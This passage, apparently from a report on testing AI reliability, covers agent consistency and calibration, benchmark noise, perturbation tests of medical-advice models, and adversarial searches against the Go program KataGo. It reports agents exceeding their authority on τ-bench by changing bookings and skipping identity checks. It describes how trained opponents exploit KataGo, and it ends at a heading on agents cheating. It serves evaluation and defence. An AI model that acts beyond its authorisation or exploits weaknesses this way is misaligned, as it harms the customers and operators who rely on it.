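The design of the fault test may explain part of the result. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and then 70%. This leaves 10.5% of faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) after all three retries. Since faults occur in a fifth of calls, about 2% of calls return an error to the agent, and an agent has a 19% chance of encountering at least one error in a ten-call task. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that agents handle breakdowns well. The rewordings, by contrast, affected every task, using typos and abbreviations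 to imitate hurried users.

#### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. The researchers measured it by asking each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. They then grouped the results by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its success rate. If an agent averages 90% confidence in a group and succeeds 55% of the time, the gap is 35 percentage points.

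An agent can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't show which answers to trust. Suppose an agent handles 70 of 100 refund requests correctly and reports 70% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but staff can't tell which 30 requests to check. A second agent with the same accuracy reports 95% confidence on its successes and 30% on its failures. Its calibration score is lower, at 0.875 out of 1, because its confidence is slightly too low on the successes and too high on the failures. Yet staff could catch every error by reviewing the low-confidence requests. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates successes from failures. On a scale where 1 is best, the second agent scores 0.97 and the first 0.79.

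Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than early ones, and Anthropic's Claude models were the best calibrated. Discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. These results are less encouraging for an airline that wants to send doubtful cases to a colleague, because it needs discrimination more than calibration. The agents also gave their ratings after finishing the task, when a refund agent would already have paid unless the airline held payments until it had seen the rating.

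#### Costly violations

On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues checked whether agents broke rules, for example by changing a booking without authority or skipping an identity check. Recent models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Serious violations, such as exposing a customer's data, were rare, but the researchers point out that even a few could rule out an agent for sensitive work. A language model, GPT-4o, judged the violations from records of each conversation, so these findings also depend on how reliable its judgments are.

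Faulty tasks distort some metrics more than others. Agents looked less accurate and less well calibrated on the full set of 50 airline tasks than on the 26 sound ones. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is rightly confident in its solution looks overconfident. Consistency changed much less predictably, because an agent can be just as consistent when it fails a faulty task as when it passes a sound one.

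Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench over the two years but barely improved on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structured tools make consistent behaviour easier than the open web does, although differences in difficulty could also matter. They connected each model to its tools in only one way on each set of tasks, and other set-ups might give different results. They also ran the models at temperature zero, which may make agents look more reliable than they would be in a product that uses a higher temperature to gain accuracy.

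### Is reliability just accuracy by another name?

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that measuring reliability separately from accuracy is redundant because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They agree that an agent that is right 100% of the time is necessarily consistent, and that it can be well calibrated by always claiming certainty. But they reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy, and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways.

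DeepMind's results suggest that models with similar accuracy can differ in consistency, even when their accuracy is nearly perfect. The top five models were within two points of one another on single attempts but 12 points apart when every answer had to be right. However, the outcome metric still partly reflects accuracy. If System B's success rate rose from 90% to 99% on every task, its consistency score would rise from 0.64 to 0.96, although its remaining failures would be just as random. Consistency scores are therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy figure beside them.

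The other objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. Brainstorming benefits from variety, and an agent that always follows the same path may adapt badly when something blocks it. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can weight each metric differently or drop it. This is reasonable for choosing a product, but it means the overall ranking doesn't suit every purpose. An airline, for example, would care far more about its agent making the same decision each time than about it taking the same steps.

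### Consistent failure and consistent success

In the Princeton study, smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. In DeepMind's exam, the weakest model was by far the least dependable. Both results can be true because an agent that fails the same task every time scores well on outcome consistency but not on pass^k, which counts only success.

| System | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | All four attempts right |
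|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 1.00 | 90% |
| System B | 90% | 0.64 | 66% |
| A weak system that always solves the same 30 of 100 tasks | 30% | 1.00 | 30% |

The weak system ties with System A for consistency but comes last when all four attempts must succeed. Similarly, of the two agents already mentioned from Princeton's public leaderboard, the less accurate one has the higher consistency score. If attempts are independent, the agent with 32.1% accuracy can get all five attempts right on at most 32% of tasks, while the agent with 80.8% accuracy gets all five right on at least 34%.

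Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. Small models may also vary less because they fail many hard tasks every time. On easy questions, a small model could look erratic. The weakest model in DeepMind's exam solved at least 98.5% of families at least once, so it could do almost all of them, but not consistently. A model's consistency therefore depends on how hard the tasks are for it, and a score from one set of tasks may not carry over to another.

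Outcome consistency is the better measure for a manager who wants to find the tasks an agent fails and route them elsewhere, while pass^k is better for judging whether customers will get the right answer every time.

### How far a single score moves by chance

Most papers on agents report accuracy from one run per task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus of KTH in Stockholm, measures how much that figure depends on chance. They collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, using three models and two programs that connect them to tools. The single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Papers often report improvements of two or three points, which chance alone could produce.

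Outcome consistency can be used to predict this noise. If C is the outcome consistency, N is the number of tasks and nothing affects all the tasks in a run together, then the standard deviation of a single-run score is

√((1 − C) / 4N)

This gives a standard deviation of 3 points for System B, with 100 tasks and a consistency of 0.64, as in the previous section, and zero for System A. On Princeton's 26 airline tasks, a consistency of 0.65 implies a standard deviation of about 6 points, so an agent might well score 75% on one day and 85% on another.

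Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus recommend running each task several times and choosing the number of runs with a power analysis, which calculates how much data a tester needs to detect a difference of a given size. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two agents and accepts a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. If both agents' scores have standard deviation σ and their true scores differ by d, each agent needs about 15.7 × σ²/d² runs of the whole test.

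| True difference in accuracy | Runs of each agent, 500 tasks (σ = 1.5 points) | Runs of each agent, 26 tasks (σ = 6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 | 566 |
| 2 points | 9 | 142 |
| 3 points | 4 | 63 |
| 5 points | 2 | 23 |
| 10 points | 1 | 6 |

A fair comparison on a test like SWE-bench Verified therefore takes roughly four to nine runs of each agent if the claimed improvement is two or three points. These are minimums because the standard deviation there was above 1.5 points, and at 2 points the comparison would take seven to 16 runs. The formula also assumes that the tester already knows σ, which can't be estimated from a single run. With five runs on 26 airline tasks, the Princeton group could reliably separate two agents only if their accuracy differed by about 11 points. This limit affects the order of any two models on the leaderboard more than the group's main finding, a trend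 across 15 models.

More runs don't make up for too few tasks. Repeating the same 26 requests gives a better estimate of how an agent does on them, but the next 26 might be harder. For an agent with 80% accuracy, the choice of 26 tasks adds a standard error of up to about 8 points, however often the tester repeats them. Giving both agents the same tasks and comparing them task by task removes some of this uncertainty, because a hard task usually lowers both scores. One unusual task can still determine the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a run in which one set-up led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, and by 0.300 on one of those tasks.

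According to the same work, the spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points does not hold for all agents and tasks, so testers should measure their own. Long jobs are likely to need the most repeats. On *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents do office work such as expense claims in real business software, results varied most on complex tasks involving several applications and least on simple tasks in a single application. An early difference between two runs changed what the agent faced at every later step. On one expense task, a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model each scored 0.80 in their best run, but Qwen's other runs varied so much that its best score was a poor predictor of its next result.

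## Experiments that change the input but not the right answer

Repeated runs show how much a system varies when nothing around it changes. In real use, inputs vary too. One customer writes "cancel my booking" and another "pls cancel my bookng", rain gets on a camera lens, or a database returns its columns in a new order. In a *perturbation test*, a tester makes a change like these that should not affect the right answer, then checks whether the system's result changes. The tester chooses ordinary changes, not ones an attacker would pick to make the system fail.

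### How a perturbation test works

An airline could test its refund agent in seven steps:

1. Choose a change that leaves the right answer alone. The testers might replace "15 January" with "Jan 15". They should avoid "03/04", which could mean 3 April or March 4 and so might change which refund is due.
2. Apply the change to requests whose correct outcome they already know, and alter nothing else.
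3. Run the agent several times on the original and altered requests, and compare the results.
4. Group the new failures, for example by ticket type or by cost to the customer. Suppose most of them involve tickets from a partner airline.
5. Trace the weakness. The logs might show that the agent copies the date into a search of the partner's database, which accepts only one format and otherwise returns "no booking".
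6. Repair it, in this case by converting every date before the search.
7. Retest on the original requests, the altered ones, and some date formats that the engineers did not use while making the repair.

The new formats matter because a fix can improve test results without removing the weakness. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) cites earlier work in which training an image classifier on one type of blur did not help it with other types.

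Testers can also change an agent's surroundings. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reads graduates' names aloud from a table. If someone swaps the first-name and surname columns, the agent should still say each name in the right order. Testing with broken tools takes more thought because a fault can change what the agent should do. If a database times out once, the agent can retry, but if it stays down, the right answer becomes "I can't check this now", and testers have to mark that as correct. In the Princeton experiments, most agents coped better with simulated faults than with rewording.

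### Two measures and why testers need both

The first measure is the ratio of accuracy after the change to accuracy before it. The second is the share of cases whose verdict changes:

R = accuracy after / accuracy before

F = cases with a different verdict / all cases

Suppose the refund agent decides 90 of 100 requests correctly. After the testers reword the requests, it gets eight of those 90 wrong and eight of the other 10 right.

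| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Wrong before | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Sixteen customers got a different decision because of how they phrased their request, but R is still 90/90, or 1.00, as if the rewording had no effect. F, the share of changed verdicts, is not enough by itself either. If all 16 decisions had gone from right to wrong, F would still be 16%, but accuracy would have fallen to 74% and R to 0.82. F counts switches in both directions, while the change in accuracy is the share of decisions that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong.

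Some verdicts would change even without the rewording. System B, the imaginary system that succeeds 90% of the time on every task, gives different results on 18% of tasks (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) when a tester runs it twice. The 16 changes in the example could therefore all be due to chance. To check, the testers need to rerun the original requests as well. If five verdicts change between two runs of the originals and 16 change after rewording, the rewording accounts for about 11.

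### Typos, tone and medical advice

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether the style of a patient's message affects the advice language models give. The MIT researchers used 61 cancer cases, each a synthetic patient summary with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from a Reddit forum. They left out conditions such as ovarian cancer, so that a patient's gender should not affect the advice.

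They then made nine changes to each message. Simple rules added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or put the whole text in capitals or lower case. A language model swapped or removed the patient's gender and made the tone more uncertain or more colourful. For example, "I've developed a rash" became "I think I've developed a rash" in the uncertain version and "Oh god, I've developed a rash" in the colourful one.

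GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, each answered every version three times at a temperature of 0.7. The smaller Llama model then extracted three decisions from each reply: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource. Gourabathina and colleagues checked these extractions by hand. They had clinicians' answers for comparison in 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the forum cases.

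The effects were largest for the question about managing at home. The figures below are percentage points above the rate at which advice changed when the models answered the original message again.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Switched to managing at home | Switched wrongly, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
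| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Every value except the 1.0 for typos was statistically significant. Values in the last column sometimes exceed those in the column before it because the last column covers only cases with a clinician's answer. MIT News, in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to manage at home. In the paper, that range describes changes in advice in either direction, and the increase in advice to manage at home was smaller.

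Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so other errors must have become rarer as wrongful reductions in care became more common. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed this shift towards the more dangerous kind of error, telling a sick person to stay at home.

Under most of the changes, the models altered their advice about seeing a clinician more often for women than for men, and more often wrongly told women not to go. With extra spaces in the message, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Advice about managing at home often varied more for men, but the models wrongly told more women to stay at home. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed the gender cues and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed, although no model guessed correctly more than 60% of the time.

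The researchers designed the changes to imitate the writing of patients with limited English, little technical experience or health anxiety. None of the altered messages came from such patients, so the study gives only indirect evidence of how models would treat them.

In a separate test on 1,333 medical cases, the models' diagnoses became about 7 percentage points less accurate under all seven changes the researchers tried. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points in a conversation of several turns and by 7.5 when the model read the original written case. That difference is small, although Gourabathina and colleagues describe the problem as worse in conversation.

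### From blurred photographs to driving

Image researchers have had a standard test of this kind, ImageNet-C, since 2019. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it from the test photographs in ImageNet, a collection that networks sort into 1,000 categories. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. They asked researchers not to train networks on ImageNet-C, because people recognise objects through distortions they have never seen before.

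The test showed that progress on clean photographs only partly carried over to corrupted ones. ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet, an older network, on clean photographs, but only about 23% fewer on corrupted ones. A companion test, ImageNet-P, counts how often a network's label changes across more than 30 versions of a photograph with tiny differences, such as a shift of one pixel at a time. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the two tests measured distinct properties.

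*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, a paper from the same year, objected that ImageNet-C leaves out blocked views, shifts and rotations, which are common in practice. Newer tests cover more of these. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models that answer questions about images under 133 settings. On one set of questions, severe darkening lowered the scores of nine of the models by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while a mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1. The worst changes, which resampled or warped the image, lowered scores by up to 34 points.

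An average would hide the fact that most mild changes lowered accuracy by a point or less, while the large losses came mainly from changes that moved or resampled pixels. A company could cause such a loss by resizing customers' photographs before giving them to the model. Saxena and colleagues also removed the images to measure how much the models relied on them. One Qwen model answered 90.7% of questions correctly with the image and 43.0% without it. Its worst drop from an altered image was 29.4 points, or about 62% of the 47.7 points it gained from having the image.

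In driving, the location of the corruption in the image matters too, because mud that hides the sky is less dangerous than mud that hides a cyclist. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) describes several driving tests derived from ImageNet-C and adds control over where the corruption falls relative to the hazard. The choice of measure can also change how robust a system appears. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), two driving models planned fairly accurate paths when sensors were faulty but scored poorly on collisions.

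Late data can be as harmful as bad data. *SWIFT* (2026) reports a simulation in which each driving command was delayed and the car kept its previous steering, throttle and brake settings until the command took effect. The driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for violations, was 75.6 with a delay of 0.1 seconds, 50.2 with 0.5 seconds and 11.3 with 1 second. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres in a second. Any driver would do worse with that delay, so the result is best read as an operating limit, which is that this system needs its commands to arrive within about a tenth of a second.

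Developers have had some success with repairs. In *PriorEye* (2026), a driving model with two kinds of memory lost 6.8% of its performance under visual corruption, while a version with one kind lost 19.6%. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that letting models adjust themselves to severe image noise during use raised the driving scores of all five models tested. But the comparison covered only ten routes and, for models with several configurations, used the best-scoring one. In a related test, the adjustment worsened performance in some scenarios, which is a reason to compare individual cases as well as averages when retesting a repair.

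### Misspelled and reworded questions

Language models show similar weaknesses. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in widely used tests and compared two commercial models with six open ones. The table gives the results for four of the eight models. Each figure is the percentage-point drop in accuracy from the most damaging change of that type, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

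| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Stray characters before and after the question | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures show that a model can be accurate on clean questions and still lose several points when the spelling is bad. A single type of change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of comparisons, so a buyer who relies on one leaderboard might choose a different model if the questions were formatted differently. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which these figures don't cover.

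Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in right and wrong answers came from wording and how much came from differences in question difficulty. In the refund example above, the total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Each of the 16 requests whose verdict changed has a variance of 0.25 across its two versions, so wording contributes 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04, or 44% of the total, even though accuracy stayed the same. In their study, wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones.

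Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that these shares are upper limits, because they ran each version only once and could not separate the effect of wording from chance. System B would score about 50% on this measure even if the questions in two runs were identical.

Step-by-step reasoning helped only a little, reducing Claude Opus 4.5's average loss on the most damaging word-level changes from 2.79 to 2.38 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fixes made while a model is in use from those made in training. It also cites evidence that models trained to follow instructions still do worse when a valid instruction uses unfamiliar phrasing.

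### Models that tie on the ordinary test

Two models can have different weaknesses even if engineers train them in the same way on the same data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test set. One model might recognise a cat mainly by its outline and another by its fur. The ordinary test can't distinguish them if both cues work on its photographs, but a blurred photograph might.

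D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary photographs, the 50 models averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs from ImageNet-C, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. If the scores were normally distributed, about 95% of the models would fall between 15% and 24%. A model's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the corrupted ones.

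The spread depended on the type of corruption. When the researchers changed the brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A larger network trained on far more data did much better on pixelated photographs, averaging 55.5%. But its standard deviation on them was still 0.8 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary photographs.

Underspecification is different from a shortcut in the training data. If every hospital in the data marks suspicious moles with ink, any model that scores well will probably rely on the ink, and the engineers need better data. When the training process is underspecified, some of the models it produces may already behave well, and stress tests can help engineers choose among them. Retraining can also change how the model behaves, so an airline can't rely on earlier stress test results after its supplier retrains the model, even if the data and the ordinary test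 score are unchanged.

### Do the altered inputs keep their meaning and look real?

Rewording a question can change its meaning. To check for this, Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge 100 samples of each change on each test, and three experts labeled 35 samples of each of the riskiest changes, such as deleted words. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the question kept all the crucial information. The check is weaker for paraphrases because GPT-4o both wrote and judged them.

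*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that 28 of 34 models did worse on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. As a check, it compared the first and last paraphrases of each question and found an average accuracy of 54% on both. This shows that the paraphrases were about equally hard, but they may still have been harder than the originals. Models may also have seen the original wording in training, which would inflate their scores on the original questions.

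The objection partly applies to the patient-message study. "I think I've developed a rash" is less definite than "I've developed a rash", and a nurse might reasonably respond differently. But changes of meaning can't explain the whole result, because putting a message in lower case doesn't change its words, and it still raised the rate of wrongful advice to stay at home by 4.6 points.

Another way to check is to see whether the same changes affect people. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave 800 versions of medical cases to four language models and 36 medical students. Changes of gender and style affected the models' decisions more than the students', which supports treating those changes as irrelevant. The students were more affected when a language model had turned a case into a conversation or summary, perhaps because the new version hid some facts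 or made them less prominent. However, the students were an imperfect standard, because they agreed with one another less often than the models did.

Some image changes can alter the right answer. *VLM-RobustBench* includes upside-down photographs and inverted colours, and both caused large drops in performance. If the question is which object is on top or what colour a car is, the model may be describing the altered image correctly, so those drops are harder to interpret than the ones from mild blur.

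Synthetic changes may also differ from the ones a system meets in use. D'Amour and colleagues tested their 50 networks on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. Accuracy varied about twice as much between networks as it did on ordinary photographs, but far less than on the pixelated ones, so artificial corruption can exaggerate the differences between models. But ten models for detecting eye disease, trained with different random starting points, also varied more on real images from a type of camera absent from their training than on the ordinary test.

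Testers can make their changes more realistic by basing them on real data. *PriorEye* used overlays captured with a real camera to imitate damaged sensors, and two of the delays in *SWIFT* were close to the measured response times of its own software. An airline could similarly take misspellings and date formats from old customer messages.

Even with realistic changes, a tester can't estimate how often a system will fail in use without knowing how often each change occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as an average weighted by real-world frequency, but their ImageNet-C score gives all 15 corruptions equal weight. If fog occurs 1% of the time and cuts a system's accuracy from 90% to 45%, the system's overall accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point, but it is wrong more often than right in fog.

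## Searching for the worst case, and proving that none exists

Testing with ordinary changes to wording or lighting reveals weaknesses that customers would soon run into anyway, but a failure that needs a rare combination of circumstances can stay hidden through many such tests. Suppose the airline's refund agent pays the wrong passenger once in every 100,000 requests. If testers send it random requests, they will need about 100,000 on average to see the first wrong payment. After 10,000 requests, there is a 90% chance that they have seen none, and after 100,000 the chance is still 37%.

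Measuring how often a failure occurs takes much longer than seeing it once. The relative error of the estimated rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed, so testers need about 100 failures to reduce the error to 10%. If the system fails once in 100,000 runs, that takes about ten million runs. An airline with a million requests a year would need ten years to collect that much evidence from its own customers.

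### Directed search

A pass or fail result gives testers no direction, because 99,999 passes all look alike. Directed search replaces it with a *margin*, a number that shows how close each run came to failing. For a self-driving car, the margin might be the shortest distance to a pedestrian during the run. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Define the failure and the margin. The car fails if the distance reaches zero.
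2. Choose what the search may vary, and how far, such as the pedestrian's speed, the glare and the delay in the sensors.
3. Run some ordinary cases in a simulator and record their margins.
4. Slightly alter the cases with the smallest margins, run them again, and keep the alterations that shrink the margin further.
5. Repeat until the margin reaches zero or the budget runs out.
6. Replay each failure and check that it could happen on a real road.

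A search like this can get stuck when every small change increases the margin, even though a failure exists elsewhere. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping a varied set of difficult cases, not just the worst one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes such a search for game-playing agents. The search is fast because it doesn't require training an opponent.

Shrinking the margin alone can also produce absurd cases, such as a pedestrian who sprints at 40 km/h. *Adaptive stress testing*, which engineers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, favours plausible ones. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise and the other aircraft's movements. It looks for the sequence that ends in failure and has the largest value of

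Σ log P(disturbance at step t)

This sum is the logarithm of the sequence's probability if the disturbances are independent. The result approximates the most likely route to failure. Engineers can use it to decide what to repair first, but not to estimate how often the system fails, because many other routes may exist.

### Recovering the true failure rate

*Importance sampling* lets testers make rare conditions common and still recover the real failure rate. They weight each failure by the probability of its case in real use divided by its probability in the test, then divide the sum of the weights by the number of runs:

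failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ (real probability / test probability), summed over the failures

Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong passenger only when the database times out (1 request in 100), a partner airline issued the ticket (1 in 100) and two passengers on the booking share a surname (1 in 10). If these conditions are independent, they coincide once in 100,000 requests. The testers simulate requests in which each condition occurs independently half the time, so all three coincide in about one of every eight runs. To correct for making failures more common, they weight each one by 0.00001/0.125, or 0.00008. In 1,000 runs they should see about 125 failures, which gives an estimated failure rate of 125 × 0.00008/1,000, or one in 100,000. This estimate has a relative error of about 8%, and random testing would need about 14 million runs to match that.

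The estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. If holiday traffic both causes timeouts and brings in partner tickets, the combination might occur once in 20,000 requests, and the estimate would be five times too low. The agent may also fail under a fourth condition that the simulator never varies, and weighting the test results can't account for those failures.

### Trained opponents against Go programs

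The clearest demonstration of directed search comes from Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, first an early version and then stronger ones that searched more. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no direct access to its weights. The adversary could win only by playing legal moves.

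The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo against early passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the repaired version and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

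This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It won 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, where a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. With only 50 games, the last figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points. More search lowers the adversary's win rate but is not a practical way to stop the attack.

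The adversary loses to human amateurs at Go. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer assistance. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Finding the weakness took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

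#### Defences and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the new version, at 32 visits, won all 50 games against the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against that version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retested this defence after KataGo had received more than twice as much training on such positions, and tested two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's usual convolutional network works mainly on small neighbourhoods, which might have explained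 why it misjudges large rings.

Each defence failed against an opponent trained to beat it. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, also gives the figure for the December 2023 version with more search.

| Program | Visits per move | Games won by the new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on more of them | 4,096 | 65% |
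| Same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't show a trend over time, because the opponents had different amounts of training. All these opponents won with some version of the ring. Another opponent beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits with a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

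The defences did make attacks harder. One new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train its victim, won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources. The fair test of a repair is therefore a new search for attacks that beat the repaired system.

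Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers cut the adversary's success from 70.44% to 23.91%. They tested it on 24 games from the earlier research rather than against an opponent trained to beat the new network, so the figure is more comparable to the result for a fixed attack. KataGo's training site reported in September 2026 that the project was training transformer models, but Tseng and colleagues' result gives little reason to expect this change alone to remove the weakness. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator also names circular groups as a continuing difficulty for Go programs.

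The same sequence of repair and new failure has occurred outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacked a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a newly trained attacker then found a different weak spot.

Games with known perfect play allow a stricter check. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, compared each move of programs trained like KataGo with the output of an exact solver. In Connect Four, 78.5% of moves were optimal, but all 60 games contained at least one mistake. Adding the solver's answers to the training raised the share of optimal moves to 84.9%, but still no game was perfect. In Chomp, where players remove squares from a grid and try not to take the poisoned corner, the same change led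 to perfect play in all 60 games on one board. However, randomly generated positions on that board exposed weaknesses that the program's own games had not reached, and it chose a best move in only 29 of 35 cases.

Some failures occur even though the network contains the information it needs. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found chess positions in which a network's middle layers had the right move but its final output did not. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searched for sequences of chess moves that make models propose illegal moves. Even when the strongest attacks worked, an incorrect internal record of the board was usually not the cause. Testing whether a system has the right information is therefore not enough to establish that it will act on it.

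### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model may behave well in 1,000 test conversations and badly in one of the next million. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate that risk from a small sample by measuring each test question's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the bad behaviour. Testers can estimate this probability by sampling many replies. If the behaviour is one exact reply, they can calculate it by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token in that reply, so they can measure a one-in-a-million chance without waiting for the reply to appear.

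The forecast concerns the riskiest question in a set. As the set grows, its highest elicitation probability rises in a regular way. If p is that probability and n is the number of questions, then −ln(−ln p) rises approximately in a straight line with ln n. In other words, each tenfold increase in questions multiplies the number of zeros in "one in 1,000,000" by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one in a million chance (six zeros) and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (four zeros). The factor is two-thirds, which gives the last three rows here:

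| Questions | Highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the highest values in the test set. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested, and most came within a factor of ten of the measured risk. The forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer that a behaviour will probably appear after release, but not to show that a system meets a requirement of one failure in 100,000.

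The method assumes that the test questions resemble the ones users will ask. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test questions from past use or a small trial release. They also note that the forecasts lack uncertainty estimates and that a test set may not capture the most extreme questions. A ring in Go would be such an extreme case, since it hardly ever appears until someone learns to make it.

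### How often agents cheat

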